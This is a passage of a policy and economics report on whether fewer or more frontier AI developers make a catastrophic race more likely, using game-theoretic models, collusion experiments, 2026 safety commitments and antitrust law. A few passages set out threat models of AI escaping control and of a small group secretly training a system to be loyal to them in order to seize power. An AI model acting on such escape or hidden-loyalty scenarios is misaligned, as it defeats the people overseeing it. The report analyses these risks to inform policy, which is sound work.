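A single rival is therefore more likely to match a small act of restraint than a group of rivals is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In UChicago Harris's account, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more carefully should lead its competitors to slow down too, and everyone can be better off. Rivals' response matters in both models, but the models differ on how dependable it is. Evidence of how rivals responded to earlier pauses would help a forecaster judge whether they will follow the next one.

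### Whose choices set the risk?

In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, so going from three developers to four cuts each one's share from a third to a quarter. This assumption isolates the effect of competition, but it may not be realistic, because a fourth developer training its own powerful models may add to the total hazard.

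Gan therefore tries a version in which each developer always contributes the same hazard at a given speed, a third of the original total. A developer now counts a third of V whatever N is, and the condition becomes

V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

| Developers | Required cut, total hazard fixed | Required cut, hazard per developer fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 7.5% a month |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
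| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In the right-hand column, the pressure to race is highest with three developers. With more than three, each developer has a smaller chance of winning the prize, and what it keeps whether or not it wins makes up more of its payoff. Each developer can therefore go more slowly when there are four or five than when there are three.

Total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan calculates, from one to five. If each of five developers went as fast as each of three, the cumulative hazard would be five thirds of the three-developer figure of 1.39, and the probability of catastrophe would be 90 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for three. Each of the five goes slower than that, but not by enough to offset the risk added by the two extra developers. Evidence that developers were becoming more careful as their number grew would therefore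 not show that the race was becoming safer.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) makes a third assumption, that the least careful developer alone determines the risk. There is an unknown threshold, and catastrophe follows if any developer's technology goes past it. A developer that is more careful than its riskiest rival gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers therefore take the same level of risk, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others. The developer that values winning most determines how low that level can be.

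With this assumption, extra competitors can reduce risk-taking. When all developers are level, any one that goes further raises the risk for everyone, including itself, by the full amount. The more rivals it has, the less a small step improves its chance of winning. Let v be the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and let α be how strongly a more powerful technology affects the result. The temptation to go a little further is then in proportion to

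α(N − 1)v ÷ (N(N + v))

| Developers | Temptation if v = 0.5 | If v = 1 | If v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.051 | 0.097 | 0.49 |

(The table uses α = 1.) Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case if the prize is fairly small. Under the formula, this means that winning must be worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth ten times that loss, the worst number is four. A developer that regards the catastrophe as human extinction probably has a v well below 1, while one that has in mind an accident for which it would pay only part of the damages could have a v far above 1.

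Even with a small prize, the favourable result isn't guaranteed. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always another equilibrium, since no developer can lower the risk by being careful alone when all are level. In Gan's model, by contrast, one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule does.

### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

In the models so far, competition affects how fast developers build. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, instead study when two firms release systems they have already built. Each firm can release now or spend one period on beta testing, which catches an unsafe system only some of the time. If a firm releases now, everyone learns whether its system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

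Suppose that a safe system earns $100 million per period, an unsafe one costs its owner $120 million, the two are equally likely, and testing always shows which kind a system is. Releasing now loses an average of $10 million in the first period, or $5 million per firm if both release and split the market. The firms would earn more in total by waiting.

If both systems turn out to be safe, a firm that releases first keeps, say, 80 per cent of the market, which is worth $30 million more to it than an even split. How often both are safe depends on how similar the systems are.

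| | Chance that both are safe | Average gain from being first |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated systems | 25% | $7.5 million |
| Systems that are both safe or both unsafe | 50% | $15 million |

If the systems are unrelated, a firm shouldn't release alone, because it would gain $7.5 million but lose $10 million. But if it expects its rival to release, its own loss is only $5 million, and releasing pays. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both release, and fear of missing out can push them into the second, which is worse. If the systems are alike, each firm gains by releasing, whether or not its rival does. Choi and colleagues call this a *race to the bottom*, in which both release early although they would do better if both waited.

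The opposite problem arises when tests are less reliable and a firm can learn from its rival's experience. Suppose that the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 55 per cent, and tests catch three quarters of unsafe systems. Being first now brings only 55 per cent of the market. The average payoffs over both periods, with firm A's first, are:

| | B releases now | B waits |
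|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | $12.0m, $12.0m | $3.8m, $20.3m |
| **A waits** | $20.3m, $3.8m | $8.1m, $8.1m |

Each firm is better off waiting, whatever the other does. If its rival releases, the waiting firm learns for free whether its own system is safe. So both wait and earn $8.1 million, when they could have earned $12 million if both had released.

Similarity between technologies therefore has two opposing effects. It makes being first more valuable, since a safe system is more likely to face a safe rival, but it also makes a rival's experience more informative. Choi and colleagues find that in their general model greater similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. They also find that, for a given advantage from being first, developers go from releasing early to waiting too long as the chance that a system is unsafe rises. If that chance is high enough, nobody releases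 early, with or without competition. Better testing can shift the outcome towards either early release or excessive waiting.

"Too long" here means longer than is best for the firms' combined profits. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe system would do great harm to the public, society is usually best off if both firms wait. Even without competitors, a firm chooses the date that is best for society only if its share of the harm from an unsafe system equals its share of the benefits from a safe one. If it gets a quarter of the benefits but bears a tenth of the harm, it will be too willing to release.

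The model fits accidents that firms survive, such as a released AI system that helps criminals break into computers. It doesn't fit the catastrophes in the other papers, because nobody can withdraw a system after losing control of it and rivals would have no chance to learn. The model also covers only two firms. A third would give each firm another rival to learn from and another that might move first, and it isn't clear which effect would matter more.

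### What happens to everything else when the number changes

The models disagree partly because they hold different things fixed.

| Model | Resources when developers are added | Risk when developers are added | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total is fixed, so each has less | Depends on how much each spends on safety | More goes to speed, and the conditional risk rises |
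| Gan, main version | Each keeps its own | The industry's total is fixed at a given speed | Each speeds up until it runs out of compute |
| Gan, second version | Each keeps its own | Each developer's contribution is fixed at a given speed | Each may slow down, but the total risk rises |
| Polborn | No limit on resources | The least careful developer sets it | Less risk-taking if the prize is small |
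| Choi and colleagues (two firms only) | Each has its own system, and the market is fixed | Each system's chance of being unsafe is fixed | Release may be earlier or later than if the firms decided together |

Gan's condition shows why a merger and an exit differ, even if both reduce three developers to two. If one developer closes, B, which is what it stood to keep, disappears. The remaining two each need a cut of 5.0 per cent a month before they will accept delay.

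If two developers merge, the new developer has 2B to protect. Suppose that it runs one project and has an even chance of winning. Its expected payoff is half of the 3B prize plus 2B, or 3.5B, while its rival's is 2.5B. A month's delay lowers either developer's chance of winning, which reduces its expected payoff by about 0.056B. This is 1.6 per cent of the merged developer's payoff and 2.25 per cent of its rival's. Adding 0.25 per cent for discounting and doubling the result, because each developer counts half the hazard, gives 3.7 per cent for the merged developer and 5.0 per cent for its rival.

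| Change from three equal developers | Required cut, total hazard fixed | Required cut, hazard per developer fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% a month | 8.3% a month |
| One closes | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Two merge | 3.7% for the merged developer, 5.0% for its rival | 5.6% and 7.5% |
| A fourth enters with its own compute | 10.6% | 8.0% |

A merged developer is more willing to wait than either of the developers left after an exit, because it has more to lose. That calculation leaves out the merged developer's combined compute, which could extend its lead or, if the two partners were behind, let it catch up with the leader. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a merger does not shrink the industry's pool but divides it among fewer firms, so a larger share should go to safety.

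A developer's exit has the same effect on the pool only if the remaining developers take over its chips. It also matters which developer leaves. In Polborn's model, the developer that values winning most is the most reckless, and its exit lets all the others be more careful. If any other developer leaves, the most reckless one is still in the race.

The effect of a new developer depends on where its chips come from and how it builds its systems. If it outbids existing developers for scarce chips, it divides the supply among more developers, which favours speed. If it brings new chips, it adds to the total hazard, even if competition doesn't make the others go faster. If it copies the leaders' methods, its systems will tend to be safe or unsafe together with theirs, which makes an early release more likely in Choi and colleagues' model.

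## Do fewer developers find it easier to slow down together?

In most race models, developers would all be better off if they all slowed down, but none gains by slowing down alone. An agreement could solve that problem if each developer believed the others would keep to it. Economists have studied a similar problem among firms that agree to keep prices high, since any firm can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. They usually find that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. That finding applies only partly to AI developers, because they share a danger that price-fixing firms don't, and because a developer that breaks an agreement might win so decisively that nobody could punish it.

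### How patient do developers have to be?

Suppose that N equal developers cooperate and share a prize worth 1 in every period. A developer that cheats takes the whole prize once, after which cooperation ends and nobody earns anything more. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next period, so that at δ = 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Cooperating forever is worth

1/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(N(1 − δ))

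and cheating is worth 1. Cooperation therefore lasts only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

This is 0.50 for two developers, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five. Each extra developer reduces everyone's share of the prize, but not the amount a developer can take by cheating.

Developers may not notice cheating at once. If a cheat keeps the whole prize for k periods before the others find out, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/N. The win could also be permanent, for instance if the cheat's AI speeds up its research so much that nobody can catch up. If that happens with probability w, and the cheat otherwise gets only one period's prize, the condition is

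δ ≥ (1 − 1/N)/(1 − w)

| Developers | Others find out after one period | After three periods | One period, 10% chance of a permanent win | One period, 20% chance of a permanent win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | Impossible |

If the chance that a win is permanent (w) is above 1/N, where N is the number of developers, they can't cooperate on these terms, however patient they are. The limit is therefore 50 per cent for two developers and 20 per cent for five. If a win is certain to be permanent, even two can't cooperate.

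### Staying out of an agreement

Having many firms is still a problem when agreements are enforced, because a firm can refuse to sign. The economist Reinhard Selten studied this in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973). In the model, firms first decide whether to join talks, those that join then agree on binding limits to their output, and finally every firm chooses how much to sell.

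A simple calculation explains this boundary. Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and a monopolist would earn 100. If all N firms join, each earns 100/N. If one firm stays out, the others do best by selling as much in total as a monopolist would. The outsider then sells half that amount, which halves the price, so it earns 25.

With three firms, a firm earns 33 by joining the cartel and 25 by staying out. With four firms the two amounts are equal, and with six a firm that joins earns only 17. Each firm would like the others to form a cartel without it. A developer outside a pact to slow AI development could gain in the same way, by continuing at full speed while the members held back.

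### What happens in the laboratory?

Firms in Selten's model can make binding contracts, but experiments test whether people cooperate without them. Participants act as firms and repeatedly choose how much to sell. The group earns most if everyone holds back, but each participant can earn more by selling a little extra. Holding back together without discussing it is called *tacit collusion*.

In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had fixed groups of two to five participants play 25 rounds without talking. Some pairs colluded. Groups of three usually sold about as much as in the Nash equilibrium. Groups of four and five didn't collude, and some sold more than the equilibrium amount.

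More time didn't change the result for four firms. Following an earlier experiment in which collusion had slowly emerged, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran similar markets for 1,200 periods. Collusion again emerged slowly with two firms, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

The evidence on three firms was unclear until *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants. It found less tacit collusion with three firms than with two, and less with four than with three.

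However, the number of firms may matter mostly because it changes what they stand to gain. With straight-line demand, perfect collusion raises profits by 12.5 per cent for two firms and 80 per cent for five. A firm that cheats on the agreement raises its profit by the same percentage again for one round. If cheating leads back to ordinary competition, collusion lasts only if firms value the next round's profit at least 0.53 times as much as this round's when there are two firms, and 0.64 times as much when there are five. The gap between these thresholds is much smaller than when a cheating firm takes everything. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) held the incentive to collude constant and found that the number of firms had no direct effect on output or profit. A forecaster should therefore ask what a developer would gain by breaking an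 agreement before giving much weight to the number of signatories.

Talking also makes a large difference. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared price-setting markets of different sizes, with and without communication between firms. Talking raised profits at every size, but most in medium-sized groups. A likely reason is that pairs often cooperate without talking, while large groups struggle to cooperate even when they can talk.

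Real cartels fit this pattern. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that when the European Commission assesses whether a merger would help firms collude tacitly, it worries mainly about two firms of similar size. Prosecuted cartels, whose members had usually talked, look very different from such pairs. Levenstein and Suslow (2011) studied 81 international cartels and found no significant link between a cartel's stability and its number of members. Both sets of cartels had been caught, so they may not be typical. Still, they suggest that five or six developers that meet and exchange information could keep an agreement that they couldn't keep without communicating.

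### When cheating endangers the cheat

Participants in these experiments never risk destroying the market, but a developer that breaks an agreement to slow down might cause a catastrophe that harms it too. It therefore has a reason to keep the agreement even if nobody would punish it for breaking it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, works through the case of two rivals. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a *stag hunt*, each prefers to race if the other races, but to pause if the other pauses. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the loss from a catastrophe and q the chance that building the AI causes one. If the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD and pausing is worth nothing. The race becomes a stag hunt when

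q > W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The post argues that many leaders of Western laboratories take the danger seriously enough for this to apply, and notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 per cent or more. A reader objected that someone who expects AI to cure ageing might value winning as highly as survival, which would raise the threshold to at least 50 per cent.

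This threshold doesn't depend on the number of developers, but the trust they need does. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing costs 100, a catastrophe costs 400 and q is 30 per cent. The payoffs to developer A are:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0 | −190 |
| **A builds** | −50 | −120 |

Pausing is A's better choice if it thinks B is at least 58 per cent likely to pause. If there are more rivals, A needs to be 58 per cent sure that all of them will pause. (This treats several builders as no worse than one, and assumes that each rival decides independently.)

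| Developers | Confidence A needs in each rival |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |

An agreement to slow down fails if even one developer thinks the danger is below the threshold, because that developer will build and the others will then prefer to race too. A larger group is more likely to include such a developer.

The post concludes that verification and reassurance are the hard part. It quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks they would fail. He argues that a few months' lead could be decisive in a tight race, so any agreement would be extremely unstable. The disagreement is partly about whether developers could detect a breach in time to respond.

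### How far would rivals go before stopping?

Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with a conversation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In their model of two firms, the danger rises as the firms advance and ends once both have stopped for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the more advanced firm's final level lies between two limits:

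- **The floor** is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point.
- **The ceiling** is where a firm would stop if it believed that its equally advanced rival had just stopped. While both are still moving, this belief is too optimistic, because it makes pulling ahead look easier than it is.

The ceiling holds for more than two firms as well, provided that each sees at once when another stops.

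In one example, a better system both raises a firm's profit and takes customers from its rival. At the ceiling, a firm's profit would grow from a further advance at a rate equal to the hazard. The floor is at a level of 1.9, with a 44 per cent chance of disaster on the way there, and the ceiling is at 3.5, with a 78 per cent chance. The table applies the same rule for sharing customers to other numbers of firms.

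| Firms | Level at which they stop, at the latest | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 89% |
| 8 | 4.4 | 91% |

The percentages depend on parameters that Fudenberg and Koh chose for illustration, but the pattern comes from how firms divide the market. A firm tied with four rivals has four fifths of the market left to win, and a firm tied with one rival has half. Going from five firms to three therefore changes little, and most of the effect comes from removing the last rival.

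The ceiling also depends on whether the danger persists after everyone stops. If it stays at the same level, stopping no longer makes anyone safe, and firms already facing a high risk have less to lose by continuing. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that if every advanced developer adds to the danger, one developer's stopping might embolden the rest by making their race less dangerous. That effect could matter more in a larger group, but they haven't modelled it.

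### Seeing rivals stop, and trusting them to

If news travels slowly, a firm that stops first lets its rival pull further ahead, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. In a second example from *Racing to Ruin*, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when the average delay is more than 15 units of time. Firms that kept racing in that example would meet disaster after one unit on average. The threshold is so much longer because the reward for stopping is large and both firms are assumed to be certain to respond rationally.

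Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm fear that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. With an average delay of two units, there are three zones of trust:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9–17% | Willing firms may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| Above about 17% | A willing firm may be ready to stop first, so racing forever becomes less likely |

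If the chance is 50 per cent, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent. The thresholds are this low because the race in the example is extremely dangerous. Firms in a less dangerous race would need more trust.

Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help. Suppose that the chance is 8 per cent. If the news takes three units of time to arrive on average, willing firms can agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes one unit, each prefers to keep going and see whether the other stops, so the agreement fails and both race. If it takes half a unit, stopping can succeed again because a willing firm knows that its rival will respond quickly. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement to stop at the same moment, so an agreement should specify who stops first or make monitoring very fast.

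### If developers can start again

Real pauses are rarely permanent, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of the fastest possible speed of development, and danger arises only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. *Pacing* means staying level with safety research.

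The result depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number for how dangerous racing is when it starts from the safe level. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and b the rate at which its rival's capability reduces it. Pacing can be an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(a − b). Racing can be one if the hazard is at most (1 − g)a. With a = 2 and b = 1, the three regions are:

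| What can be an equilibrium | Effective hazard if g = 0.5 | If g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, but not lasting pacing | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Both | 0.5–1.0 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 |

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms then give up less growth by waiting for it. Firms don't cooperate when the danger is low, because each would rather take the risk. A developer that believes the danger is small will therefore see little point in an agreement, even if its rivals offer to honour one.

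In the middle region, what a firm does depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead earns 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. If it expects the rival to slow down once they are level, it slows down too. Gan finds that one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, but for the same reason, it may bring a larger response if the others already expect to cooperate.

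Pacing is harder when rivals can see a model only when its developer releases it, because a developer that cheats can build up a lead before anyone reacts. The calculation below uses the paper's formula with g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety.

| Hazard | Longest delay before release that still permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
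| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any delay |

The units are arbitrary, but raising the hazard by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, allows a delay seven times as long. The paper suggests that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside a developer, could shorten the delay by reporting progress before release.

The model has only two firms. If five developers each monitored all the others, they would need 20 separate arrangements, whereas two developers would need only two. A shared evaluator that reported to everyone would need access to only five companies, so good institutions could remove much of the disadvantage of a larger group.

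### What developers agreed to in 2026

Three attempts to slow the race or make it safer attracted wide attention in 2026. The first was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by mid-September. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI, but it didn't commit the signatories' employers to anything.

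In September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing capability research so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). Neither promise limits speed, but a later limit would need this kind of monitoring.

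On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it asks each company to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
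- a committee of the board, also independent, to review the findings.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly about safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense.

| | Who made a commitment | To what | Legally binding? | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No company | Nothing | No | No |
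| Amodei's essay and the replies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators | No | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Safety controls and audits | No | No |

The accord covers five of the seven developers that count as leading by either capability or compute in 2026. Moonshot AI and Z AI, both Chinese, are outside it. Their absence does the signatories little harm, since the accord doesn't include a slowdown. If it did, the signatories would face Selten's problem, which might take an agreement between states to solve.

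Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before by arriving early. In the model, audits could still reduce danger by making developers devote more compute to safety. If all three raise safety's share of their compute from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. But because development is then safer, they also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. Under a common rule on research, the same increase in safety's share would reduce the probability to 4 per cent.

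The accord could still be worthwhile despite these figures. A fall from 75 to 54 per cent would be large, and the model doesn't measure how well auditors would work. Companies that have never had an outside auditor also have to start using one before they can verify a limit on speed. But the accord doesn't require them to publish audit results, so rivals may learn nothing about how far ahead a developer is. Requiring publication would probably do more for a future agreement to slow down than adding another layer of internal control.

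### Would competition law allow it?

Competition law is usually meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. American courts treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in themselves. They judge many other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan points to guidance from the US Department of Justice that applies this test to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

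| Agreement | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|
| Shared safety tests, standards and incident reports | Often permissible, if companies don't also exchange plans for prices or products |
| A common limit on research compute or release dates | Uncertain, because it restricts competition to build a better product |
| Prices, customers or the amount of service to sell | Illegal |

A safety motive might not make an agreement in the middle row legal under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because firms can't argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could reply that they would be limiting a dangerous activity rather than the price of a service, but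 a court might not accept the distinction.

European competition law can also apply to agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required, even though the companies hadn't fixed prices. An AI pact would differ in holding back a more dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but the case shows that agreements about the pace of development aren't automatically exempt from competition law.

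Even the accord's meetings carry some risk. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Legislation would be safer for the companies, because a firm can obey a legal limit without making an agreement with its rivals.

### Who gains from a slower race?

A small group of developers with good monitoring and regular meetings can more easily keep a safety agreement, but also collude as a cartel. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

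For example, the market with $225 billion of customer spending supports three developers, each earning $25 billion a year before the $25 billion it spends to stay at the frontier. If they agree to halve that spending and customers keep spending the same amount, each developer gains $12.5 billion a year, even if the pact makes nobody safer.

Defenders can answer that a profitable agreement may still prevent a catastrophe, and that profits help it last because developers have more to lose by breaking it. Customers might also gain because, as Gan notes, a limit on capability research would move compute towards serving them. But the model doesn't include prices and can't show whether customers would be better off overall, and they would certainly wait longer for more capable systems.

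The way an agreement treats newcomers is one test of its motive. Halving the cost of staying at the frontier would leave room for a fourth developer, which would earn about $14.1 billion a year before spending $12.5 billion. If it could join the agreement on the same terms, each of the four would make only about $1.6 billion a year. Established developers that want to protect their profits would therefore try to keep it out, for example by requiring an expensive licence. Some entry rules may be necessary for safety, but their cost should depend on how dangerous a developer's system is, not on how recently the developer entered the market.

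## What changes if governments take over or merge the projects?

A government could suddenly reduce the number of leading developers by merging its country's firms into a national project. But states, as well as firms, compete over AI. The seven developers that lead by either capability or compute in 2026 come from two countries. If the United States merged its five into one project, the number of leading developers would fall from seven to three, but the two states would still be rivals.

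### Three arrangements

Gan's earlier model of shared hazard allows a rough comparison, assuming four equal developers, two in each of two countries, and the same illustrative inputs. The table shows how large a cut in the cumulative hazard each decision-maker needs before it will accept a month's delay. A smaller number means a slower race.

| Arrangement | Cut needed for a month's delay |
|---|---|
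| Four firms race separately | 10.6% |
| Each country has one project | 3.7% |
| The two countries share one project | 0.25% |

In that model, each national project has as much to protect as a merged developer, so it needs the same 3.7 per cent cut.

A government could get the same result without a merger by holding its two firms to a common rule. The firms would then slow down together, and the calculation would again give 3.7 per cent, because joint decision-making slows the race in this model.

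The comparison assumes that governments value winning no more than their firms do. If a government values the prize ten times as much, the 3.7 per cent rises to 7.1 per cent. If each month of head start also counts for twice as much, because the contest is now about military power, the figure rises to 13.7 per cent, and the two national projects would race harder than the four firms did.

### A rule at home and a rival abroad

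A domestic rule does not restrict the other country. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country with a foreign follower six months behind it. If the leader spent 0.06 per cent of its compute on research, the share a common rule would set if there were no foreign rival, a follower racing at full speed would overtake it after about 14 months.

| Leading country's policy | Probability of catastrophe in either country |
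|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| Smallest research share that keeps the lead (0.85%) | 72% |
| Best constant research share (2.5%) | 57% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% |

The ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent, if one ignores the follower. But it slows the leader most at the end of the takeoff period, when systems are most dangerous. The follower catches up, so both countries have highly dangerous systems at once. A forecaster who knows only that a government has slowed its own developers therefore can't tell whether total risk rose or fell.

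These figures apply only if the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff period, for example because it can then protect the rest of the world. If the follower must also complete its own takeoff period, the probability is 99 per cent at full speed and 86 per cent under the policy with extra safety research.

### The case for a single Western project

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper sets out the arguments for and against merging Western AGI projects. The simplest argument for merging them is that a single project would have no Western competitor to beat.

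A merger could also lengthen the lead over China by pooling compute, and the project could use the extra time for safety work. The five American developers that Epoch AI studied had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given capability. If a merged project used the same share of its compute for research as OpenAI, it would progress nearly twice as fast as OpenAI. That is probably an upper limit, because Forethought also expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive.

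Security might also improve. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, and it would probably have access to the government's best protection. A rival that steals a model's weights can wipe out a lead in a day. If a project has an eight-month lead and a one in four chance of losing it to such a theft, its expected lead is only six months.

Another argument is that each project adds a separate chance of disaster. If five projects each have a 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes control, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one builds such an AI is 23 per cent. But if they all use similar methods, one flaw could affect all five, and five projects would be only slightly more dangerous than one.

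### The case against

China might respond to an American merger by merging its own developers. Suppose American developers are 24 months from a dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers are 30 months from it. If an American merger cuts the remaining time by a quarter, American developers would reach that level in 18 months, and their lead would double from 6 months to 12. If a Chinese merger has the same effect, Chinese developers would reach it in 22.5 months, and the American lead would be 4.5 months, which is less than before either merger. Both countries would also reach the dangerous level sooner.

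Forethought notes that China could instead try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A project created to beat China might also be politically harder to pause.

The domestic benefits of a single project may be smaller than they look. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain several separate firms. Firms also have some reasons to compete on safety. They can examine each other's products, publish safety research to look more responsible, and sell more if customers can recognise a safer system. A single project is also a more tempting target for security threats, and a government could protect several firms or require them to protect themselves.

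Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. Competing firms have to sell access to their best systems to keep up with each other, but a single project could keep its best system for itself. Few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A small group might secretly train the system to be loyal to them, then use it to seize control of the government.

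A careful design could reduce that danger. The project might do only safety testing and *pre-training*, the first and most expensive stage of training, and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought doubts that such limits would hold once the project was very powerful. A single project would not need to sell access to survive, as firms with rivals do, so access would depend on a policy that someone could reverse.

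Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, although it thinks that how projects are designed matters more than how many there are. Its conclusion depends partly on its estimate that catastrophe from misaligned AI is less than 10 per cent likely. Someone with a much higher estimate has more reason to accept concentrated power, provided that a merger would slow the race.

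Forethought also argues that rising costs don't make a single project inevitable, because two projects can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. The formula √(S/F) is stricter. It requires total revenue of four times the fixed cost, because two firms would spend half their revenue on serving customers. By either standard, a market that keeps growing can support more than one project.

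### Which arguments depend on the size of the lead?

Most of them do, though in different directions.

| Argument | If the foreign rival is a month behind | If it is two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Less racing at home | Small benefit, because the foreign rival still creates pressure to hurry | Large benefit |
| More time for safety | Very useful, if the rival doesn't speed up too | Less needed |
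| Better security | Protects a month's lead | Protects two years' lead |
| Stronger foreign reaction | Could erase the lead | Working faster won't close the gap soon, so theft or sabotage becomes more attractive |
| Concentrated power | The foreign rival limits what the project can do | Almost nobody can limit it |
| No domestic rival to expose errors | A problem | Equally a problem |

A long lead makes it easier for a single project to slow down, but also more dangerous if the wrong people control it. CAISI put Chinese developers six to eight months behind in general capability in mid-2026, and Epoch AI put open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, about four months behind. With gaps that small, a merged American project would still face pressure from China, and a Chinese merger could plausibly cancel the American merger's gains.

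### What states do when one is behind

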